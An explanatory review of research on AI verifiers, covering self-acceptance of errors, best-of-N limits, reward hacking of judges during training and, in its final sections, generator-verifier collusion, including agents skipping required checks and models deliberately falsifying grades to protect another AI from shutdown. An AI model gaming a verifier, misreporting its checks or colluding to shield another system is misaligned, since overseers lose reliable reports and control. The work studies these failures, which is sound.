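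*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models accept their own mistakes. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality was, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones, so this rate is partly specific to medical images.

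A lenient verifier would accept many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To test whether verifiers are especially likely to accept their own errors, Jin and colleagues had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers without being told who had written them. They collected 122,364 judgments and adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own comparable errors.

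Hiding the original answer from the verifier did not prevent it from making similar mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 76% of the time and answered correctly only 8% of the time.

Asking the same model a narrower question worked better. Suppose the model says that a shadow is in the left lung, then on a second attempt says it is in the right. Jin and colleagues turned each disagreement like this into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on, and gave it to a fresh copy of the model that had seen neither answer. In a trial, this overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. The method depends on the second attempt producing a different answer.

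### Preference or inability?

Many earlier studies reported that language models prefer their own writing when they act as judges. These studies typically showed a judge its own answer beside another model's and counted how often it chose its own when the other was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that the judge has already failed these questions, so it may be unable to tell which answer is better and may choose a bad one whoever wrote it.

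One paper repeated four earlier studies of whether AI judges prefer their own answers, this time with a control. Whenever a judge had given a bad answer, the researchers replaced it with an equally bad answer to the same question from another model and asked the judge to vote again. If the judge preferred its own work, it should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

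What remains is concentrated in certain models and tasks. The figures below come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from news summaries.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Difference from the vote for another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
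| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Larger models more often kept a real preference for their own answers, while GPT-4 favoured the other model's bad summaries over its own. For Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge, more than a third of the measured preference remained. On maths problems, most of the measured preference disappeared. The 89.6% is an average over these cases.

This objection also applies to the medical-image study, because a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it could answer. Jin and colleagues adjusted statistically for how lenient each verifier was on each question. Verifiers still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, though the adjustment may not fully account for the difference in questions. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the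 six verifiers also favoured their own right answers. On average, their preference for their own answers was 7 points stronger when the answers were wrong, but this varied from 26 points stronger for one model to 7 points weaker for another.

The remedy for a verifier that accepts wrong answers depends on why it accepts them. If it accepts an error because the answer resembles its own work, a different model of equal ability should do better. If it accepts the error because the question is too hard for it, a different model helps only if that model can answer the question. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the second case is more common.

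### Does a verifier from another family help?

Lu and colleagues found that the gains from verification were largest when the verifier and the generator came from different families, especially for strong reasoning models. They also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing those. Verifiers accepted more of the generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, even when the models came from different families.

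Lu and colleagues may have underestimated the benefit of using a verifier from a separate family, because they counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families although they share a developer. Their averages also did not hold the strength of the generator fixed. When a strong Qwen3 model checked other families, some of the solutions came from much weaker models. Weak models make errors that are easier to see, as Zhou and colleagues showed, and they leave more room for improvement. Some of the advantage of strong verifiers across families could therefore come from checking weaker generators.

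Gorbett and colleagues reached a less encouraging result with 15 open models from five families. Both models in a pair judged the same fixed claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The researchers took the verdicts from probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text.

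With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim, was only slightly lower across families (8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% within families). With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

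The rise came from two of the five families, which contained a single model each. Both models were less accurate than average and could appear only in pairs that crossed families, so they raised the error rates of those pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the second type of probe gave 8.4% both within and across families. The first type still showed a drop of about one point, but not when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

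Correlation makes so little difference because two models that are each often wrong will sometimes be wrong together by chance. Suppose the first model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. The formula for false agreement then gives these results for different second models:

| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | False claims both accept | First model's errors it also makes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
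| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| Another family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| Another family, less accurate | 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% | 49% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% | 41% |

Switching to a model from a different family helps if the new model is equally accurate, but the benefit disappears if its error rate is 26% instead of 20%. Switching to a model from the same family with a 15% error rate helps just as much as switching to an equally accurate model from a different family.

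Lu and colleagues base much of their case on the contrast with a model checking itself, which Gorbett and colleagues did not test. A written solution can also mislead a verifier in a way that a bare claim cannot, because the verifier follows the generator's reasoning and may be less likely to object if it would have reasoned the same way. Most of the work that people want verifiers to check is closer to a written solution than to a bare claim, so the results of Lu and colleagues are closer to practice. However, their averages mix the effect of model family with the effect of generator strength. A cleaner test would give several equally accurate verifiers the same solutions from one strong generator.

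Until somebody runs that test, it seems reasonable to avoid having a model check itself, and to treat a verifier from a different family as a small advantage that doesn't justify giving up much accuracy. Individual pairs vary far more than families do. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset, so a developer can learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by knowing who made the models.

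### Reading activations instead of answers

A model's activations may contain information that its answer leaves out, so a probe that reads them might catch errors that the answer misses. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with models' answers on the same claims. When the models answered yes or no, pairs of them accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, largely because they said yes too often. The researchers then adjusted the threshold for a yes so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. After that, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, and pairs of probes did so 9.1% of the time.

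Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. If errors were independent, two written verdicts would wrongly agree on 9.3% of false claims, and two probes on 5.4%. Correlated errors added 4.0 points for the written verdicts and 3.7 for the probes, so two probes were no more independent of each other than two written verdicts. The probes also had the advantage of training on claims with known answers, which people would not have for work they cannot check.

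Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. Of the 10% of claims it ranked as most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. It was much less reliable on kinds of claims it had not trained on. The classifier did no better with both models' activations than with those of the better single model. An ordinary truth probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, found the shared errors better than the classifier did.

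## What happens when work is selected or trained to pass the verifier?

Most of the error rates so far come from answers that were not selected for passing the verifier. In practice, developers use verifiers to choose among many attempts or to train the generator, and training can change which wrong answers the generator writes.

### Sampling until something passes

Suppose a developer samples N answers to a problem and submits one that the verifier accepts, picking at random if several pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that the submitted answer is right. As before, let p be the chance that one answer is right, and let the verifier accept right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate f. One answer then passes with probability

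s = pa + (1 − p)f

The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted answer is right with probability pa/s, however many others the developer sampled. Multiplying the two gives

chance of submitting a right answer = (pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches pa/s, the verifier's precision. Extra samples make the developer more likely to have something to submit, but they don't make what the developer submits more likely to be right.

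For example, suppose a generator is right 20% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 35% of all answers (s), and 54% of the accepted answers are right (precision).

| Answers sampled | At least one is right | Developer submits a right answer | Developer submits a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 16% | 65% |
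| 2 | 36% | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| 5 | 67% | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| 10 | 89% | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 54% | 46% | Almost 0% |

A hundred samples almost certainly include a right answer, but the developer still submits a wrong one 46% of the time. Iyengar gives a real example that uses a majority vote as the verifier. With enough attempts, Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of maths problems, but its most common answer was right on only about 43% of them.

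Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect verifier limits the accuracy a model can reach through repeated attempts. They used the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests to decide which programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

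The researchers also gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

The best number of attempts is so low because tasks differ in difficulty. Programs for easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which correct programs are rare. On a task that the generator in the table gets right only 2% of the time, precision falls to 9%, so a developer who keeps sampling until a program passes will submit a wrong one 91% of the time.

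### Stronger generators and more judges

Iyengar used programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released to measure what share of wrong programs the ordinary tests accept. Across 17 models, this share rose steadily with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when the verifier was a language model. But Stroebl and colleagues reported that, of the programs the tests accept, a larger share is wrong when the model is weaker.

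Both findings can be true, because one measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests and the other measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose every correct program passes. A weak model is right 10% of the time, and 5% of its wrong programs pass. A strong model is right 90% of the time, and 30% of its wrong programs pass. About 31% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but anyone who measured the tests on the weak model would greatly underestimate the share of the strong model's wrong programs that pass.

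For verifiers that give a score, the passing mark explains much of the effect. With the same mark for both generators, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar set a separate mark for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the 70B model. Developers who replace the generator should therefore measure the verifier again.

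Adding judges may do little to improve verification. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a maths benchmark. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of these answers. A majority of nine judges, drawn at random with repeats, accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, while a single judge accepted 50.7%. The majority also accepted more of the right answers, 95.5% compared with 93.1% for a single judge.

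Extra judges lower precision whenever they increase f by a larger factor than they increase a. Here f rose by 5% and a by 3%, so precision over all the answers fell slightly. The share of problems solved barely changed, with effects between a loss of 0.3 points and a gain of 0.1, but the developer would have paid for nine times as many verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fewer judges accepted the wrong answers, and the majority verdict raised average precision from 57% to 64%.

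Many systems submit the answer with the highest score, rather than a random one that passes. With enough samples, success then depends on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are. Weaver's combined score picked a correct answer for 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it picked a correct answer for about 43% of problems, less than the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

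### When the verdict is the reward

Selection doesn't change f for a given problem, since a wrong answer is as likely to pass on the hundredth attempt as on the first, but training can. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to a problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when such verifiers make mistakes, and concludes that the rate of mistakes matters less than whether the generator can learn to trigger them.

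Retraining a generator on the answers a verifier accepts can raise the verifier's false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts), even if the verifier doesn't change. In a simplified case, suppose 1% of a generator's answers show a habit that makes them wrong but always gets them accepted. The verifier accepts the 30% of its other answers that are right and rejects the rest. In each round, developers retrain the generator on its accepted answers, which reinforces the habit but barely improves the other answers. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the habit by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After five rounds, the habit appears in 81% of answers, accuracy has fallen from 30% to 6%, and the false acceptance rate has risen from 1.4% to 86%.

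Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how a verifier's mistakes affect training, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained small models with this program as the verifier and added mistakes to its verdicts. Random mistakes mostly just slowed learning. Rejecting right answers in a certain format also mostly just slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. But when the verifier accepted near misses, the models stopped improving early. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, after which almost every answer earned the same reward.

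In two further tests, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy after training was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but rewarding "python" taught the model to write a pretend program and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the false acceptance rate started very low, and that a verifier with more errors sometimes did less damage than one with fewer.

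Experimenters planted those mistakes, but training can also exploit mistakes a verifier makes on its own. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school maths problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, so one of them was right only about 20% of the time. That model judged its own answers and was then trained to produce more of the kind it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at 20%.

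The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. Before training, a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.5, compared with less than 1.1 afterwards. When Chenyu Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the known ones, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, so rewarding the judge's approval seems to have caused the inflation.

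The acceptance rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. The gap must therefore be small on tasks that a generator nearly always gets right, but it can be much larger on harder tasks. Models that could reason freely got 76–88% of the problems right, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

### How often verifiers accept wrong work

The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed report a wide range of error rates:

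| Verifier | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that compares maths answers with a key | 0% | 10.4% |
| A language model judging maths answers | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| A maths reward model, tested on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| A weak language model applying written criteria in medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| The same, in science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

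Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models usually err by accepting wrong ones. Many of the verifiers in the review had a trusted answer to compare with, which nobody would have for work that humans cannot check. Almost all the error rates come from fixed sets of answers, so they may understate how often a verifier errs once a generator trains against it.

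Some model judges are much easier for a generator to exploit than others. In one study, researchers gave judges responses with no real content. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. Larger judges were not reliably safer. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Generators can also discover such weaknesses on their own. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the judge accepted.

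Verifiers that are programs, such as test suites, have exploitable gaps too. In 28.5% of a sample of software tasks, an AI system that searched for these gaps found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

### How much error can training tolerate?

Training against an imperfect verifier often works. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems using a judge that had no access to the right answers. The judge gave the probability that an answer was right, and they had adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. The Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when it was trained with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards brought no clear gain, so the judge's verdicts seem to have caused the improvement.

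The judge did less well on problems that the model usually failed. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, when only 17% were. Training with the judge on those problems still raised accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the answer key was used. This difference could be due to chance.

Training can still work when a verifier's errors are random. If a right answer earns the reward with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, the average push towards right answers is proportional to a − f. For the language model in the second row of the table, this is 0.84 − 0.34, or 0.5, so learning should be slower than with a perfect verifier but go in the right direction. Learning stops when a − f is zero, and the generator gets worse when a − f is negative.

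Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on simple programming problems. They chose problems at random and reversed the test results for all of a model's attempts at them. Reversing 20% of the results leaves a − f at 0.6, so the reward and the learning signal fall by less than half. The trained model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from training without errors. At 30% it lost about 2 points, and at 40% it fell substantially. The true losses could be larger, given the uncertainty in these figures.

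Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors are not random. An 8-billion-parameter generator's score peaked at 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.90 when real tests were used. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.70 and later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers do not claim a general limit on how much error is tolerable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the generator worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They regard accuracy as only a rough guide.

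The most encouraging results come from studies where the verifier's errors were random or the judge was larger than the generator. The judge used by Agnihotri and Kapoor had about 15 times as many parameters as the model it trained. The prospects are worse when a weaker verifier checks a stronger generator, but training can still work. In the debate experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a solver trained against a weaker judge, without a critic, finished within 5 points of one trained on known answers.

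Shared errors also do more damage than random ones. In another study in the review, researchers replaced right answers in the answer key with the generator's wrong answers, much as a verifier with the same blind spots might do. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. A correction designed for random errors did not help, even when it used the true error rates.

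Training can also improve what the verifier checks at the expense of what it overlooks. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that improved in reasoning and mathematics after training against a judge. But in translation into English, the share of its answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the original text instead.

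### Verifiers that adopt the generator's answer

A verifier that reads the generator's explanation may adopt the generator's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a monitor that flagged far fewer actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, but also a case in which the reasoning helped the monitor notice harm.

Wording can have a similar effect in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a generator against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained generator's solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

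Even the proposed answer itself can sway a verifier. Chenyu Zhou told a judge to solve each problem again before deciding whether a proposed answer was right, but it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, even with the proposed answer still in view.

The judge got only about 7% of these problems wrong when it solved them independently. A verifier that accepts an answer only when it matches its own solution will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge's false acceptance rate was 72%, which shows that the proposed answer was influencing what it presented as a fresh solution.

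### Refreshing, holding out and withholding

Developers can retrain the verifier on the wrong answers that have fooled it. This made Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers harder to fool, although the training needed problems with known answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining a judge on known weaknesses cut its average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found responses that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

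Occasional access to a perfect verifier also helps, but no such verifier exists for work that nobody can check. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect verifier every 10 training steps was enough to get past a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the model kept using the word that the faulty verifier rewarded.

A second verifier that plays no part in training or selection can reveal that the first has become unreliable. It may share some of the first one's blind spots, however. After training with the Qwen judge, Chenyu Zhou gave the answers to judges that had not been involved:

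| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Acceptance rose for every judge, so training had done more than exploit a quirk of one model. It rose least for the Llama judge, and a developer who saw the two judges' verdicts diverge would have had a warning. Using the panel of three as the reward did not solve the problem. The same kind of convincing error appeared without training, when Chenyu Zhou generated many answers and let a judge pick the best.

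The second verifier may be more useful if it checks the work in a different way. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained to meet written criteria. A strong judge did not make more mistakes in applying the criteria as training went on, but judges that did not use the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. This points to a fault in the criteria, which a more accurate judge using the same criteria would not have revealed. The second verifier can give this kind of warning only if nobody uses it to select models. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one it rates highest also selects for its mistakes.

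Withholding the explanation, or making the verifier answer first, removes much of the generator's influence. Chenyu Zhou also used the verdicts of a judge that answered independently as the reward, and the judge's false acceptance rate stayed at zero throughout training. But the verifier's own ability limits this protection. A verifier that can solve only half of the problems may reject half of the right answers. It would also accept 21% to 30% of the wrong ones if it chose the same wrong option as the generator as often as Kim and colleagues found that models do.

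Comparing answers also works only when they are short enough to compare, such as numbers, because two correct proofs or programs can look completely different. A developer can remove the commentary from a program before the verifier reads it, but in a proof the reasoning is what needs checking.

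## Could the generator and the verifier collude?

So far, verifiers have accepted wrong work because they could not see what was wrong with it, or because training had found their weak spots. A verifier could also see the fault and accept the work anyway, or stop looking because it has got used to accepting. A verifier colludes when it accepts work it should reject because it has an understanding with the generator or is loyal to it. Collusion is hard to detect because an accepted wrong answer looks the same whatever the reason for accepting it.

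### Four explanations for one missed error

Suppose a verifier accepts a program that contains a bug. It may share a blind spot with the generator, so neither can detect this kind of bug. It may be lenient towards every generator. It may have learned to accept this generator's work because doing so earned both models rewards. Or it may have detected the bug but not reported it, to protect the generator. Only the last two are collusion, and only the last requires intent to deceive.

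The explanations predict different results when the same bug turns up in other circumstances:

| Explanation | What the verifier would do |
| --- | --- |
| Shared blind spot | Miss this kind of bug whoever wrote the program, but catch other kinds |
| General leniency | Accept many kinds of bug, whoever wrote the program |
| Habit of mutual acceptance | Accept the program after a history with this partner, but reject it when its memory is empty |
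| Deliberate protection | Accept the program when a rejection would harm the generator, but reject it when nothing depends on the verdict |

An experimenter can therefore keep the faulty programs fixed and change one circumstance at a time. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of them when it has no history with the author and nothing is at stake. Those acceptances must come from blind spots or leniency, and the verifier's results on other kinds of bug would show which. If the rate rises to 45% after a run of friendly exchanges, the history accounts for 15 percentage points. If it rises to 60% when the verifier also learns that a rejection will get the author shut down, the stakes account for another 15. If the programs changed too, a verifier that merely prefers writing like its own could look loyal.

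People rarely have such comparisons outside experiments. When METR used AI agents to read transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, one of the models often favoured the agent whose transcript it was reading. That might be loyalty, but the model may have just believed the explanations in the transcript.

### Can developers design collusion out?

A common worry is that very capable AI systems assigned to check one another would collude instead. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that developers can readily avoid this. Collusion is hardest when there are many different systems with little contact, each makes a single decision without seeing what the others did, and one defector is enough to ruin the plan.

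Developers can choose the second set of conditions, and Drexler thinks they often have practical reasons to. Several models compete to propose answers, and differently trained critics compete to find faults. Each model gets only the information its task requires, and none remembers earlier cases. Drexler claims that such arrangements are possible, but models could still collude in badly designed ones.

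Adding critics makes collusion less likely only if they decide independently. If each critic has a 90% chance of colluding, ten independent critics will all collude 35% of the time, and thirty will do so 4% of the time. If the critics are copies that always decide alike, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. Copies share the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so each can predict the others well, and a developer should count them as one critic. Models from different companies are less alike, but they learned from much of the same text and their errors overlap, and their willingness to collude could overlap too.

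Letting a single objection block an answer also means rejecting some good work. If each of ten independent critics wrongly objects to 5% of good work, about 40% of good work will receive at least one objection. An objection therefore needs to come with evidence that somebody can confirm.

Limiting communication does not rule out coordination. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. It also cites work in which models that could not communicate made the same choice more often if they came from the same family. The verifier also has to read the generator's work, so the two are not fully cut off from each other. But sellers in a market can watch each other's prices and respond. A verifier that makes one decision and never learns what followed has much less information to use for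 coordinating, so this objection is weaker against Drexler's full design than against a ban on messages alone.

The verifier must also gain more from exposing faults than from accepting work, as the critic does in a debate. A reward that seems neutral can fail this requirement. Suppose a verifier earns one point for each correct verdict, and the generator is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer unread earns an average of 0.8 points per answer, while rejecting every answer earns 0.2. The advantage of blind acceptance grows as the generator improves. If the generator is right with probability p, a correct rejection must earn p/(1 − p) times as much as a correct acceptance to remove that advantage, which is 4 times as much at 80% and 19 times at 95%.

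A broader objection is that systems much more intelligent than their designers would find some way to cooperate whenever they all stood to gain. This is most persuasive for systems that have goals beyond the question they are answering. Drexler wants to avoid building such systems and to use ones that answer one question at a time. If training produces lasting goals anyway, the limits on memory and contact must hold against systems trying to get around them, and experiments on today's models cannot show that those limits would hold. The objection is also stronger against the usual arrangement of one generator and one verifier than against the large mixed groups that Drexler describes.

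### Paying the inspector

Firms have a similar problem with their supervisors. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) considers an employer, an inspector and a worker who makes parts. The employer sees only that the parts arrive, so the inspector tests a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the inspector and the worker cannot make private deals, a flat wage is enough to keep the inspector honest, because the inspector gains nothing by lying. The employer can then base the worker's pay on the report.

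Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. If reported faults reduce the worker's pay, the inspector can report fewer faults in exchange for a share of the pay the worker keeps. In Tirole's example, the inspector becomes useless at any wage. The payment is often something other than money. Tirole cites studies of two French public bodies in which foremen revealed little about their workshops and mostly sided with their workers.

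One remedy is to pay the inspector for each fault reported. Let B be what the worker loses when the inspector reports a fault, which is also the most the worker would pay for silence. Let k be the share of that payment that is worth anything to the inspector, since favours are often worth less to the person who receives them than they cost. Let w be the reward for reporting the fault. If the fault comes to light later with probability q, and the inspector then pays a penalty F, reporting is the better choice when

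w + qF > kB

For example, if the worker would lose 100 by being reported and half of any side payment is wasted, the inspector can gain at most 50 from silence. Without a penalty, the reward for reporting must exceed 50. If a silent inspector faces a 20% chance of a penalty of 200, a reward of just over 10 is enough.

The formula assumes that the inspector cannot invent faults. If faults are easy to invent, the reward encourages false alarms, and if it is larger than B, the two can even report an imaginary fault and split the profit. Paying for reports therefore suits faults with evidence that is hard to fake, such as an input that makes a program crash. Tirole also points out that the employer can tie the inspector's pay to a later outcome that depends on the quality of the parts. For work that people cannot check, there may be no such outcome for years, so q is close to zero and the employer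 has to rely on the reward to deter collusion.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers a different kind of collusion, in which the worker pays the inspector to stop looking. It shows that the employer can ignore this possibility if inspection is likely to produce information at low cost. The AI equivalent would be a verifier that skims the work and accepts it. Rewarding the verifier for the faults it documents gives it a reason to keep reading.

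The comparison with AI is loose, because the closest thing a model has to a wage is its training reward, and what it learned may persist after that reward stops. A generator also usually has nothing to offer a verifier in return for approval, unless the two check each other's work and can trade favourable verdicts. One-way checking prevents that trade, but it does not help if the verifier wants to protect the generator for its own sake, because the verifier then needs nothing in return.

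Tirole adds that long relationships make side deals easier to enforce, and suggests this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Cahyono tested a similar idea with AI agents.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each checked a Python function for bugs, exchanged messages, and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. But each log ran to at least 2,000 characters and a message could hold only 200, so an agent had to reject to follow the rules. Agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the truth about the work, and accepting usually earned the points, for the reason given above.

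Acceptance therefore began as an adaptation to a rule that nobody could satisfy. Cahyono regards it as a reasonable one, and is more concerned about whether it stopped once the reward did. For each of three models, the study took 15 pairs that had accepted each other's work at least twice and continued from that point under changed conditions:

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
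| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept after learning that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Both accept after the reward stops and they lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remaining agent accepts a new partner's work, without the reward | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| New partner accepts the remaining agent's work, without the reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent accepts faulty work once complete logs can be sent | 0% | 0% | 4% |

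Replacing one partner broke up the pair but did not change the agent that stayed. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well, even when it was a different model. Mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 such runs, and in every combination of models it returned more often than it arose between two fresh agents.

These results support Drexler's use of verifiers without memory, since those verifiers did not carry the habit over. They count against relying on another part of his design, the mixture of models, which gave little protection while the reward still favoured acceptance. The easiest precaution is to start a fresh verifier for each piece of work, though even fresh agents may learn the same habit from a faulty reward if they go on to work together.

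The agents seem to have accepted work without the complete log out of habit rather than to protect their partners. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked the agents whether the complete log had arrived, and told them that their partner would lose 10 points if it had not. Agents that had been accepting work without the log admitted this in all 60 answers. The habit also ended at once when complete logs could be sent, which made the rule possible to follow. Agents from the established pairs then rejected 133 of 135 pieces of faulty work, almost the same as agents with no history.

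The high percentages in the table's first row show how often agents skipped a required check. They are not false acceptance rates, since much of the accepted work was correct. Cahyono also selected pairs that had already formed the habit of skipping the check, and the habit was weaker on another kind of task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searching a database learned that the reward had stopped, both agents accepted in only 1 of 25 rounds. Real checking would carry the same risk where verifiers keep a long memory, judge each other and have a rule they cannot follow, but developers can avoid all three conditions.

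### Protecting a colleague

The agents in that experiment told the auditor the truth, but Potter and colleagues (2026) found models that did not. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight leading models they tested acted to protect another AI system without being asked, in some cases by deliberately putting errors into their reports. The models protected even an uncooperative system, though less strongly than a cooperative one.

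*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, describes the grading tasks. In one, a model graded another agent's financial results, which showed steady losses and deserved the lowest grade. The model knew that this grade would get the agent shut down. In another, it scored 20 of the agent's outputs, which the experimenters had designed to fail. Grades higher than the work deserved are hard to explain as a shared blind spot in these tasks, and general leniency would not explain why grades depended on how well the model and the agent had worked together.

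The replication found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size varied. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. The models therefore do not seem to favor other AI systems over humans. They may be reluctant to cause harm, but neither study established why they behave this way.

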